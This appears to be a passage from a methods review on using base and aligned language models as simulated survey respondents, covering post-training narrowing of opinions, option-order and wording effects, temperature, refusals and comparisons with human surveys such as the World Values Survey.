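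The 213 wins are less independent than they look, because 97 of the 235 comparisons involved models from one family, Qwen. Correlation also doesn't measure the overall level, so a model could win its comparison and still be useless for estimating how many people accept.

These results may not carry over to surveys, even though a survey question has no history of play. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Suh and colleagues in which aligned models were dramatically worse than base models at predicting opinions without extra training. For opinions, whether raters approve of the common answer probably matters more than whether there is a history of play. An aligned model may therefore be a reasonable guide to the norms people voice but a poor guide to attitudes they would rather not admit. Even the norms in its answers are partly those of the raters, who may come from another country.

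### Whether a persona prompt can bring other views back

Each persona prompt in a silicon sample asks for a particular point of view, so the sample doesn't rely on the model's default answer. If an aligned model could adopt any view on request, a default that favours one side would matter little. Dierking and colleagues tested this by training models towards one side of a disagreement and checking whether they could still take the other.

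They used CDEval, a set of everyday dilemmas based on Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of culture, one of which runs from collectivism to individualism. Each dilemma has two reasonable solutions, one for each end of a dimension. The team trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one end, then tested them on new dilemmas, including ones about work and family, which they had kept out of the training.

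When the prompt gave no instructions, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the new dilemmas, even if the base model had leaned the other way. Dierking and colleagues call this default collapse. With more training, the models also became worse at choosing the other side when explicitly prompted to, which they call steerability loss. Steerability loss was more severe when β was larger, under both RLHF and DPO. The models kept the ability to argue for the other side longer in free-text answers, but that declined too.

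A model could fail in this way because it won't give the requested answer or because it can't identify that answer. So the team also asked the models which of two solutions expressed a given value. The models also failed this test on most of the dilemmas where steering failed. In Llama 3.1, a little extra training on such questions, covering both sides, raised recognition and steerability from near zero to over 90% and left most of the trained default in place. The ability appears to have been easy to restore, though some of the improvement may come from the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt.

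This training was deliberately one-sided, whereas developers of public models train for many goals at once. The experiment shows that post-training can make a persona prompt ineffective, but not how far this has happened in any particular chatbot.

In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) tested base and aligned versions of six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, as their developers released them. In the first of two studies, each prompt described a person who belonged to one group and liked, disliked or felt neutral about a group of the same kind, such as a Muslim who dislikes atheists. The model had to express that person's opinion. Base models gave an opinion consistent with the prompt nearly 80% of the time, and aligned models did so almost 20 percentage points less often.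 A third of the prompts called for dislike, and about a third of the base models' answers were negative, compared with 9% of the aligned models'.

When the researchers asked for the same people's views on cargo shorts, the gaps mostly disappeared, and aligned models did slightly better. This fits the reward formula, since raters have little reason to penalise an opinion about shorts. But gaps can be large even when the subject is harmless. Some of the largest occurred when people were grouped by favourite colour, and aligned models were much less likely to offer an opinion at all.

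The second study compared models with 1,322 Americans who had earlier given four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. Lyman and colleagues gave each model the age, gender, class, party and ideology of every respondent and asked for the same lists. Aligned models used more positive and less extreme words than base models. They matched people better than base models did on how often they mentioned social groups, but worse on extremity. Alignment overcorrected the base models' errors in positive and negative tone. People and base models both used harsher words for Republicans than for Democrats, but the difference was much smaller in aligned models, so a researcher using them to study hostility between the parties would have missed much of it.

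*The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models* (2025) found that 12 models' errors on cultural scenarios from 75 countries were related to how the models represented a culture's norms relative to ethical principles. The conflict between the norms and the principles tended to be worse in instruction-tuned models, and it especially limited their adaptation to non-Western and low-income regions.

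### Which stage of training narrows the answers

Neuman and Coleman's compromise is a model that has had instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on instructions and responses) but no reward-based training. This makes sense if most of the narrowing happens during reward-based training.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, checked this for Olmo 3, whose developers published the model after every training stage. They used 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. The Think versions reason at length before answering, the Instruct versions answer directly, and the RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reward-based training. The researchers generated 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, from summaries to questions about values. They measured how much the responses differed in meaning by the average distance between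 their embeddings.

| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Final reward stage | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | only stage | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity. For Think, supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all of the loss, so stopping after that stage would have preserved little. Karouzos and colleagues link this to the fine-tuning data, because two other language models wrote all of the Think examples, while the Instruct examples came from more sources. The two models aren't independent, though, because Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some diversity from there. Turning off the reasoning in the Think models didn't restore the lost diversity.

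RL-Zero kept most of its diversity despite reward-based training. Most of its versions were trained with rewards for mathematics, code or following instructions, which don't favour one opinion over another. What developers reward may therefore affect diversity more than whether they use rewards.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) found a different pattern in another series of models. Liu asked each question in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, several times and measured the share of questions for which all of a model's answers meant the same thing. This was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. The share also varied a great deal between models. It was 28.5% for an aligned Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, compared with 1.0% for its base version, but only 0.5% for a model trained with the Tulu 3 recipe.

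Models described as "instruction-tuned only" can fall at different points between a base model and an aligned one. A researcher considering such a model should find out who or what wrote the fine-tuning examples, and should compare its range of answers with the base model's. Even a model with a wide range can be inaccurate, because it could give 16 very different answers that hardly anyone in the target population would give.

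### Consensus and disagreement in SimBench

SimBench compares the spread of models' answers with human data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the top score, 40.80, which means it covered about 40% of the distance from a uniform guess to a perfect match. The best base model, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, scored 15.90. Instruction tuning raised the score of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 13.34 to 27.61. Some smaller models scored lower after tuning, and the tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored −21.36.

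Each doubling of a model's parameter count added roughly the same number of points to its score. Letting models reason for longer didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly, to 39.46, with a reasoning budget of 4,000 tokens.

Instruction tuning improves scores on average but lowers them on the questions that divide people most, which matters for studying culture. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed. Their measure was normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people divide equally among the options. Tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on questions with near-consensus. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew (r = −0.94), reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss beyond that. For a question with two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds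 to a split of about 76 to 24. The worked example's 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97, which is in the range where tuning lowered the score.

Hu and colleagues also separated two effects of tuning. A direct effect, which they attribute to better instruction-following, added 6.46 points, while the narrower spread of answers subtracted 1.74. The net effect is positive, but the narrowing does more harm to research on questions that divide people.

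SimBench's comparison of base and aligned models mixes the effect of training with the effect of how the answers were collected. For base models, SimBench read the token probabilities of the options. It asked aligned models to state percentages, because this worked much better for them than reading probabilities. An aligned model that answers "agree" 88% of the time might still estimate that 60% of a population agrees. SimBench therefore shows that large aligned models can be better at estimating a distribution, but not that their own answers reproduce one. This difference in method may partly explain why SimBench favours large aligned models overall, while Shapira and colleagues, who read token probabilities from both kinds of model, found such a large advantage for base models in repeated games.

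Even the best models usually did worse than a uniform guess on questions about manipulative attitudes, conspiracy beliefs and which jokes are funny. They also lost accuracy when asked about a specific group instead of a whole population. The loss was 1.2 points for groups defined by gender, 5.0 for political groups and 9.9 for groups defined by how religious they are. The losses would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, because Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ strongly. But someone studying cultural differences is most likely to ask that kind of question.

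Evaluations of newer models use other tests. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports results on the SOUL-Index, which combines 23 datasets on conversation, social simulation, role play and judgement. Claude Opus 5 scored 64.9, and a 9-billion-parameter model trained to imitate users scored 65.7. SimBench uses a different scale, so the rise from 41 there to 65 here doesn't measure progress. The small model's advantage was greatest in conversation, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would simulate survey responses.

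Other tests cast doubt on using size as a guide to choosing a model. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), smaller OpenAI models scored nearly 4 points higher on average than larger ones, and extra reasoning again didn't help. MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* describes a 2026 study of how well eight models reproduce similarities and differences among 170 countries in areas such as food, religion and holidays. Newer instruction-tuned models did better than older ones, but larger models weren't reliably better.

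### Training a model on people's answers

A researcher can also fine-tune a model on real respondents' survey answers, so that it learns how common each answer was. For the questions and population in the survey, this corrects the errors from writing rates, filters and rewards. The training data must include the minority's answers, because training on the majority answer alone would push its probability towards 100%.

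The difficulty is with questions and groups that the survey didn't cover. SimBench tested this kind of generalisation with Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on a large collection of psychology experiments. Centaur scored 8.54, better than its base model but well below the ordinary instruction-tuned version, which scored 16.56. Centaur did keep the base model's ability to represent divided opinion, while the instruction-tuned version did well on questions on which most people agree. Laboratory experiments differ from opinion surveys, so a model trained on surveys might do better on survey questions.

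Dierking and colleagues propose a way to keep the benefits of reward-based training while controlling the spread of opinions. The developer chooses a target distribution, and training penalises the model for moving away from it. In theory, the resulting odds are a weighted geometric average of the target odds and the odds that rewards alone would produce. If rewards alone would produce 88% agreement and the target is 60%, equal weights give odds of √(7.39 × 1.5) = 3.33, or 77% agreement. A stronger penalty brings the figure closer to 60%. In a preliminary test with Llama 3, a practical version of the method moved the model's answers towards the target. But the method requires a target, and a researcher trying to find out what a population thinks doesn't yet know what the target should be.

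A small pilot survey could supply part of it. *Beyond the Mean* examines whether a model can recover a wider population's views from such a sample, using a survey on COVID-19 misinformation. It compares prompting, statistical correction and a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small part of the network. It also evaluates more than the marginal distributions, which is sensible because the pilot sample alone can estimate those. Fine-tuning is worthwhile only if it improves on that estimate or predicts something the pilot didn't measure, such as answers to new questions.

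To test a model fine-tuned on survey data fairly, a researcher has to keep whole questions and whole groups out of the training data. If she holds back only some respondents, the model can do well by repeating the answer shares it saw in training. When a base model matches a survey it hasn't seen, that is some evidence that text carries the culture's opinions, but a model fine-tuned on that survey would match it either way.

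### Matching the version to the claim

A base model is the better starting point for claims about how divided a population is, or about attitudes that raters would discourage. It needs a prompt that leads naturally to an answer, such as a half-finished questionnaire. When Shapira and colleagues replaced their structured format with looser wording, the share of probability on valid moves fell from about 90% to below 10%. Base models are unavailable for most commercial systems, and they aren't pure records of human writing. Olmo 3's base model, for instance, was trained on a good deal of machine-written material.

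An aligned model works better when people mostly agree, when the task has complicated instructions, or when the researcher wants the model to estimate percentages explicitly. It is risky for hostile, extreme or unpopular views. Lyman and colleagues found neither kind of model better for every purpose. They recommend first checking that a model can do the task and express the full range of views, then comparing its answers with those of a human sample, even a small one.

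If both versions are available, it makes sense to run both and report the difference. In the worked example, the base model's 50% is closer to the true 60% than the aligned model's 88%. But if 80% of the population had agreed and fewer of those who agreed had written, the same two models could have resulted, and the aligned one would have been closer. The researcher would need answers from people to know which case she was in.

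## Asking the questions so that the answer is not noise

Comparing a model's answers with people's makes sense only if the model's answers are fairly steady. Two prompts that mean the same thing can produce answers that differ more than the answers of people in two countries.

### Three ways to get a distribution

Reading token probabilities takes the least computation. The researcher writes out the question, lists the answers as A, B and so on, ends with "Answer:" and reads the probability of each letter coming next. Dividing each probability by their total makes them add up to 1. One run gives the whole distribution with no sampling error. The method also suits base models, which may never reach a usable answer when writing freely.

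Rescaling the probabilities of the answer options to sum to 100% can hide how little probability the model gave them. If A has a probability of 0.06 and B has 0.04, the result is a 60–40 split, even though 90% of the probability went to something else, such as a refusal or a second question. The researcher should therefore report the options' total probability before rescaling. An instruction-tuned model may also give one letter a higher probability and then write a different answer. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) cites work that found such mismatches more than half the time for some models.

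Repeated sampling works with any model and counts what the model actually writes. It needs many runs. If the true split on a question is 60–40, 100 answers give a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and halving that error takes 400 answers. The usual sign of failure is that the answers hardly vary. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, ten models answered each prompt 12 times, and on average 87% of the replies matched the most common one, so more runs would mostly have repeated that reply.

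The third method is to ask the model what percentage of a population would give each answer, as SimBench does with aligned models. These estimates can't show how answers to different questions are related unless the researcher asks about combinations. The researcher can catch some bad estimates with simple arithmetic. If a model puts agreement at 70% among women and 50% among men, its figure for everyone should be close to 60%, so a figure of 75% would be inconsistent.

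### Option order and labels

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave an early warning about token probabilities in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, while nearly all answer "no" when asked if they have given birth in the past year. The base models' answers were about equally spread out on both questions.

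The letters explained much of this. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put the answers in every possible order (or a large sample of orders) and measured what they call A-bias:

A-bias = average probability of choosing "A" − 1 ÷ number of options

Suppose a small model gives "A" a probability of 80% whatever A stands for. It then seems to describe a population that is 80% male when "male" is listed first and 80% female when "female" is. Its A-bias is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and the average over both orders is 50–50. The real base models behaved much like this. Averaged over orders, their answers were close to uniform on every question, whatever the model's size. The answers of instruction-tuned models varied more between questions. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

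Even a model that ignores the question will be closest to some group. If it spreads its answers evenly across the options, that will be the group whose answers are most evenly split. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models were closest to Americans who were poorer, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic. These groups also had the most evenly spread answers in the surveys the study used.

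The census prompts didn't mention a country or a kind of person, so there was little reason to expect the models' answers to match the average American's. But the same pattern appeared with opinion surveys.

Many newer models are much less sensitive to the order of options. *RBCorr* (2026) found that larger and instruction-tuned models usually spread their choices more evenly over the labels. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested recent models and found that the option listed first gained only about 2 percentage points. In 83% of the combinations of model and question, the answer was the same in all 33 runs, 12 of which used the reverse order. GPT-5 mini was the exception, as order moved its answers by up to 23 points towards the last option in a yes/no format, but by 16 points towards the first option when it restated its view in its own words.

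Small models are still unreliable when the order of the answers changes. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for a version of Phi-3 with about 3.5 billion parameters, and average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, order alone caused a fourfold change in one bias score for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Even current reasoning models can lean heavily towards one answer on yes-or-no questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean towards yes and others towards no.

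*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that neither telling a model that the options are in random order nor asking it to reason first removes the bias caused by their order. For models that run only on a developer's servers and return text, it concludes that the only workable remedy is to vary the order and average the results. But an average can hide how much the order affects a model's answers. Suppose one model agrees with a statement 62% of the time in one order and 58% in the other, while a second agrees 95% and 25% of the time. Both average 60%, but the second is mostly responding to position. Publishing the result for each order lets readers see the difference.

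### Wording, scales and the middle option

Number scales can produce errors that shuffling does not fix. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used small Qwen and Llama models to simulate respondents to 42 European Social Survey questions in 30 countries. Most prompts gave the scale only as numbers, such as "0-10". With Qwen, the order of the countries was reversed on 11 questions, and on 10 of those the numbers ran against the direction of the question. For one of these, which asked whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, the correlation between the simulated and real country averages was −0.82.

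When Wang named the two ends of the scale in words, nearly all the reversals in a test batch went away. The survey's human respondents had seen a labelled card, so people and models had answered different questions in the original comparison. Without this check, a researcher could easily have concluded that the model had false beliefs about these countries.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tests three assumptions behind studies that use surveys to decide which culture a model resembles. Stability means the result doesn't depend on trivial features of the test. Extrapolability means a model that resembles a culture on some issues will resemble it on others. Steerability means a prompt can make a model answer like people from a particular culture.

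"Randomness, Not Representation" (Khan et al., 2025) tested whether models' answers stay stable when the format of a question changes. Five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 180 questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Reversing the scale, or asking for the answer in words instead of as a number, often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries on a scale from 0 to 1. The models also judged pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, for example individualist against collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions.

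An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking of countries when they used a four-point scale that forced a choice. When they added a middle option, "no preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. This doesn't prove that the model is impartial, since post-training may have taught it to give this answer whenever it can. The two formats measure different things, so a researcher comparing a model with a survey should give the model the same options that people had.

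### Prompt language and the name of the country

A prompt can indicate a population by the language it is written in, by naming the country, or both. *LLMs and Cultural Values* compared these approaches for 11 countries and ten models released by early 2025, using questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's survey of cultural dimensions. The table gives the average correlation between models and people across countries.

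| Prompt | Hofstede dimensions | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, country named | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, country named | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Changing the language shifted the answers about as much as naming the country did, but much of that shift was unrelated to differences between the countries' people. A researcher who asks in both languages so has reason to treat the English answers as the main estimate, although newer models may handle other languages better. Even when the country was named, the ten models' answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

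A prompt that doesn't specify whose point of view to answer from can also distort the results. When asked how important leisure is in its life, GPT-4 sometimes answered "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining that an AI needs no leisure, so an average of its answers doesn't represent any person's view.

Wang measured how much of a simulated sample's success comes from the country's name. When prompts gave Qwen only a respondent's gender, age and year of birth, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country raised it to 0.52, and giving the country alone worked just as well. False country names gave worse results than no name, which shows that Qwen was using the name.

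When a prompt names a country, the model may draw on what surveys have found about that country or on what people say about it, and the rankings look the same in both cases. Caricature is a warning sign that the model is drawing on reputation, as when Llama, asked to answer as a Russian, began several replies with "Comrade". It also helps to include questions on which a country's reputation and its survey results are known to differ, since the two explanations predict different answers only on those questions.

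To test steerability, Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. The models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Software that improved the prompt using real survey answers reduced the ratio to 1.9, which means another country's population was still a better stand-in than the model. Part of this gap probably comes from the method, because a model at a temperature of 0 gives a single answer option, such as "agree", while a country's figure is an average over thousands of people.

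### How much detail a persona needs

Describing a person more fully can make a model's answers less accurate. In Wang's experiment, a full profile of 20 characteristics gave a median correlation of 0.44, lower than the country's name alone gave. Adding income, education and occupation made the country averages less accurate, even on questions about income.

For *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini answer 15 attitude questions. They then measured how much of the variance in the answers the personas' characteristics could explain, on a scale where the total variance of human answers is 1.

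| Respondents | Variance explained by the persona |
|---|---|
| People | 0.192 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.468 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 |

Simulated people with the same age, job, religion and values rarely disagree, although real people with the same profile often do. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. Asking the model again restores little of the disagreement, since the variation between repeated runs was only 12% of the variation among real people that their profiles don't explain.

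The models also relied on a few characteristics, mainly those closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers removed the most influential one from the persona, the second most influential took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. So if a persona mentions religion and the question is about abortion, religion will probably predict the simulated answers much better than it predicts real ones. A researcher who reports that link is partly reporting the effect of her own choice to mention religion. She can check this by leaving religion out and seeing how much the answers change.

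Another choice is whether to ask the questions one at a time or all together. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, compared slow sampling, where the model starts afresh for each question or small block of questions, with fast sampling, where it gets the whole questionnaire in one prompt. They used GPT-5.4 and personas based on 2,012 Singaporeans who had answered the World Values Survey, and simulated each person 30 times with each method.

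| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time per simulated person | 20 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Total cost | $604 | $302 |
| Average error in the mean, in human standard deviations | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Share of the human spread kept | 24% | 23% |
| Match with links between immigration attitudes (correlation) | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Match with links between moral attitudes (correlation) | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Fast sampling was cheaper than slow sampling and at least as accurate, so the usual worry that earlier questions will affect later answers is little reason to use slow sampling. But slow sampling also kept some related questions together, including those on immigration, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a model sees every question alone. Fast sampling can also make people's attitudes look more consistent than they are. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link between attitudes to casual sex and to sex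 before marriage was 0.40 among Singaporeans, 0.57 with slow sampling and 0.88 with fast sampling.

The simulated Singaporeans barely disagreed with each other, and neither method solved this larger problem. All of them said that theft, bribery and political violence are never justifiable, while a few real respondents accepted each one. The exception was homosexuality, where both methods kept at least 66% of the spread in the human answers. Lam and colleagues think the model has learned that Singapore is divided on this subject.

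### Temperature

A higher temperature makes answers more varied, so it may look like a cure for too little disagreement. In the worked example, the aligned model agrees 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, which is odds of 7.39. Changing the temperature to T raises the odds to the power 1/T:

- at T = 0.5, the odds are 7.39² = 54.6, or 98% agreement
- at T = 2, the odds are √7.39 = 2.72, or 73% agreement
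- at T = 4.9, the odds are about 1.5, or 60% agreement

The last setting matches the first population, in which 60% agree, only because the researcher already knew the answer and tuned the temperature to fit. No temperature could match the second population, in which only a third agree, because raising the temperature moves the figure towards 50% and never past it. Temperature also affects the answers to every question, from every persona, at once, although people are far more divided on some questions than on others.

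A temperature of 1 is the natural choice for repeated sampling. A temperature of 0 makes a study easier to repeat but loses the distribution of answers. If the result depends heavily on the temperature, the researcher should report it at several temperatures.

### Refusals

Models sometimes decline to answer or give a reply that fits none of the options. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, 93.5% of replies were usable, but the rate varied by model, question and prompt. Qwen always gave a usable answer, while GPT-4 did so 77% of the time. With prompts that asked for a general human view, GPT-4's rate was 91% in English and 36% in Farsi. Across all the models, questions about pride in one's country and whether abortion is justifiable got the fewest usable replies.

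Leaving out refusals can badly distort a result. Suppose a model would accept abortion in 50 of 100 runs and reject it in the other 50, but its safety training turns 40 of the rejections into refusals. Of the 60 answers left, 50 accept abortion, so the researcher reports 83% acceptance. It is safer to report a range, in this case from 50% if all 40 refusals replaced rejections to 90% if they all replaced acceptances.

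Specific prompts reduce refusals. The rate of usable replies rose from 90% when prompts specified no point of view to 97% when English prompts named a country. Rewording a question to avoid refusals is riskier, because the new wording may no longer match the survey.

### The Inglehart–Welzel map

Attempts to place language models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map involve all these choices. The map plots countries as points on two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and taking part in public life. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, including religion, national pride and respect for authority, to secular-rational values.

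A country's position on the map depends on its average answers to ten questions, which cover happiness, trust, authority, petitions, God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and the qualities children should learn. Principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many measurements in a few, finds the two weighted sums of these answers that capture the most variation between countries. A researcher can apply the same weights to a language model's ten answers to place it on the map. The method needs all ten answers, so a model that keeps refusing to answer one of the questions can't be placed.

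In 2024 Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on a map of cultural values covering 107 countries and territories. When the prompt named no country, the models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Their average position was (3.35, 0.50), well into the self-expression half. The team attributed this pattern to the training data. Naming a country in the prompt moved the models closer to that country's real position in most cases, but not all.

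An Duy Nguyen and Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad tested how steady such positions are in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They asked 12 models the ten questions in English with 30 versions of the instructions. These combined a neutral, a friendly or a combative tone with ten ways of describing the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a typical person". They also repeated one version ten times with different random seeds. For each model and question, they calculated their noise-to-signal ratio, in which anything above 1 is a failure:

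ratio = (seed noise + prompt noise) ÷ signal

Each term is a standard deviation, and the signal is that of the 12 models' average answers.

The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that had enough answers, and reached as high as 5.56. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions. Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to the gaps between countries. Two models had no position on the map because they refused some questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT, a model made for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride.

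The number of failures depends partly on how the two kinds of noise are combined. With seed noise of 0.3, prompt noise of 0.9 and a signal of 1.0, adding the noise gives a ratio of (0.3 + 0.9) ÷ 1.0 = 1.2, a failure. But if the two are independent, it is their variances that add, not their standard deviations, and the ratio is √(0.3² + 0.9²) ÷ 1.0 = 0.95, a pass. Nguyen and Ahmad chose simple addition as a cautious upper limit on the noise, so a ratio slightly above 1 doesn't prove that the noise is larger than the signal. Adding variances instead can reduce a ratio by at most 29%, however, so the 14 combinations with ratios above 2 would fail either way.

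A student of culture should also check how the signal is defined, because here it is the spread between models rather than between countries. Suppose the 12 models' averages on a ten-point question have a standard deviation of 0.2, countries' averages have a standard deviation of 2, and one model's combined noise is 0.3. The ratio of noise to signal is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, so the model fails, even though its noise is small compared with the differences between countries. For a claim about countries, the better denominator is the spread between countries, which Khan and colleagues used.

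Low noise doesn't make a position correct. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, one of the steadiest models, was consistent enough to pass on all ten questions, yet its position was above the top of the published map, far from most countries. A question can also look reliable overall when one model's answers vary. On homosexuality, several models always gave the highest score, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its first answer under 25 of the 29 other prompts.

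Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, to get around AceGPT's refusals. This wording made the question the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they returned to the survey's wording, the median fell to 0.95.

The Western lean remained despite all of this. All ten models with a position were in the self-expression half, including those from China, and their average was only 0.39 units from that of Tao and colleagues' models. Random noise would have scattered them over both halves. The cause of the lean is less clear. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training data alone explains it, since models built for other regions didn't move towards those regions, and they suggest that it may come from using a short English questionnaire as much as from the models. The claim that these models lean towards self-expression when asked in English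 is therefore well supported, but finer claims, such as that one model is closer to Sweden than to Canada, usually aren't.

Even a steady position is based on only ten questions. Khan and colleagues tested extrapolability, which is whether a few cultural dimensions predict the rest. They sorted 65 countries into groups using some of Hofstede's six dimensions and compared the groups with those based on all six. With only one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance for both the models' answers and people's. The poor match is therefore partly due to culture itself, since countries that agree on one dimension often differ on another.

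### Varying the prompt on purpose

Khan and colleagues recommend registering a study's design in advance, because a researcher who picks the prompt after seeing the results could support many different conclusions. Before starting, she can fix one main prompt and a set of alternatives that differ in order, wording and tone, then report the results for all of them.

Using the same set for every country has a further benefit. Suppose five wordings of a question give these percentages of agreement.

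| Wording | Country A | Country B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 50 | 12 |
| 2 | 70 | 59 | 11 |
| 3 | 55 | 44 | 11 |
| 4 | 66 | 53 | 13 |
| 5 | 57 | 46 | 11 |

Country A's figure varies by 15 points depending on the wording, so no single wording gives a trustworthy level. The difference between the countries varies by only 2 points, because a change in wording shifts both figures by a similar amount. The claim that the model's answers show more agreement for country A than for the other country is therefore much safer than the claim that 62% of country A's people agree.

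This works only for errors that affect both countries alike. In Wang's experiment, the model misread the direction of some unlabelled scales, which reversed the differences between countries. Five wordings that all used the same unlabelled numbers would have given the same wrong order of countries, so at least one of the alternatives should use a different answer format.

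## Comparing model answers with human surveys

If a model's answers show the same difference between two countries under every rewording, that difference is a stable feature of the answers. Answers from people are needed to tell whether the countries themselves differ in that way. A model can match a survey in some ways and not in others, and each kind of match supports a different claim.

| What matches the survey | What a researcher can then claim, for the questions tested |
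|---|---|
| The average answer to each question | What the population rates higher or lower |
| The share giving each answer | How common each view is |
| The spread of answers within each group | How much similar people disagree |
| The gaps between groups | Which groups differ, and by how much |
| The links between answers to different questions | Which opinions go together |
| Regression coefficients | How an opinion varies with one characteristic, with the others held constant |

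A model can pass an early test and still fail a later one. Suppose 40 of 50 young people and 20 of 50 old people in a survey agree with a statement, which makes 60% overall. If a model's answers have 20 of the young and 40 of the old agreeing, the total is still 60%, but the age difference is reversed.

### The first tests, on American voters

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was the first large model to do well on several of these tests. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, compared it with respondents to the American National Election Studies. They introduced the term algorithmic fidelity for the degree to which a model, told to answer as a given group, reproduces that group's attitudes and how they relate to one another. They proposed four criteria, which Amirova, Fteropoulli and colleagues (2024), in *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of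 Large Language Models*, later adapted for interviews:

- Readers can't tell the model's answers from human ones.
- Readers can work out from an answer what kind of person the prompt described.
- The answer follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
- Ideas, personal characteristics and behaviour are related as they are in human data.

Only the last criterion concerns a population, so every answer in a silicon sample could meet the other three even if the sample as a whole had the wrong share of each opinion.

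Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a description of each survey respondent, including party and ideology, and had it complete a sentence about how that person voted.

| Republican share of the two-party vote | Survey | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% |

The Republican share in GPT-3's answers is close to the share among survey respondents, but between 2016 and 2020 it rose by 4 points while the respondents' share fell by 6.5 points. This may be because GPT-3's training text ended before the 2020 election.

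Predicted and reported votes correlated at 0.90 or above in all three years. However, most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate, so a model told a person's party can often predict their vote from that alone. For independents who leaned towards neither party, the correlation was far lower, and close to zero in 2020.

In another of the studies, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 eleven of a person's real survey answers and had it predict the twelfth, repeating this for each of the twelve questions. The associations between predicted and real answers were about as strong as those within the survey itself. This supports using a model to fill a gap in a questionnaire that someone has mostly completed. It is much weaker evidence that a model could invent all twelve answers, because a person supplied the other eleven each time. An appendix also shows that, on some questions,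 the percentage of GPT-3's predictions giving each answer was far from the survey's, even though the associations matched.

In a more sceptical test published in 2024, Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 answer as each of 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 election surveys, 30 times per person. The questions were "feeling thermometers", on which people rate groups such as Muslims or Republicans from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

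ChatGPT ranked the groups in nearly the right order, and each of its averages was within one standard deviation of the human average. That is a lenient test, because the standard deviation measures how much individuals differ, often by 20 points or more, while a sample of 7,530 people estimates the average to within a point.

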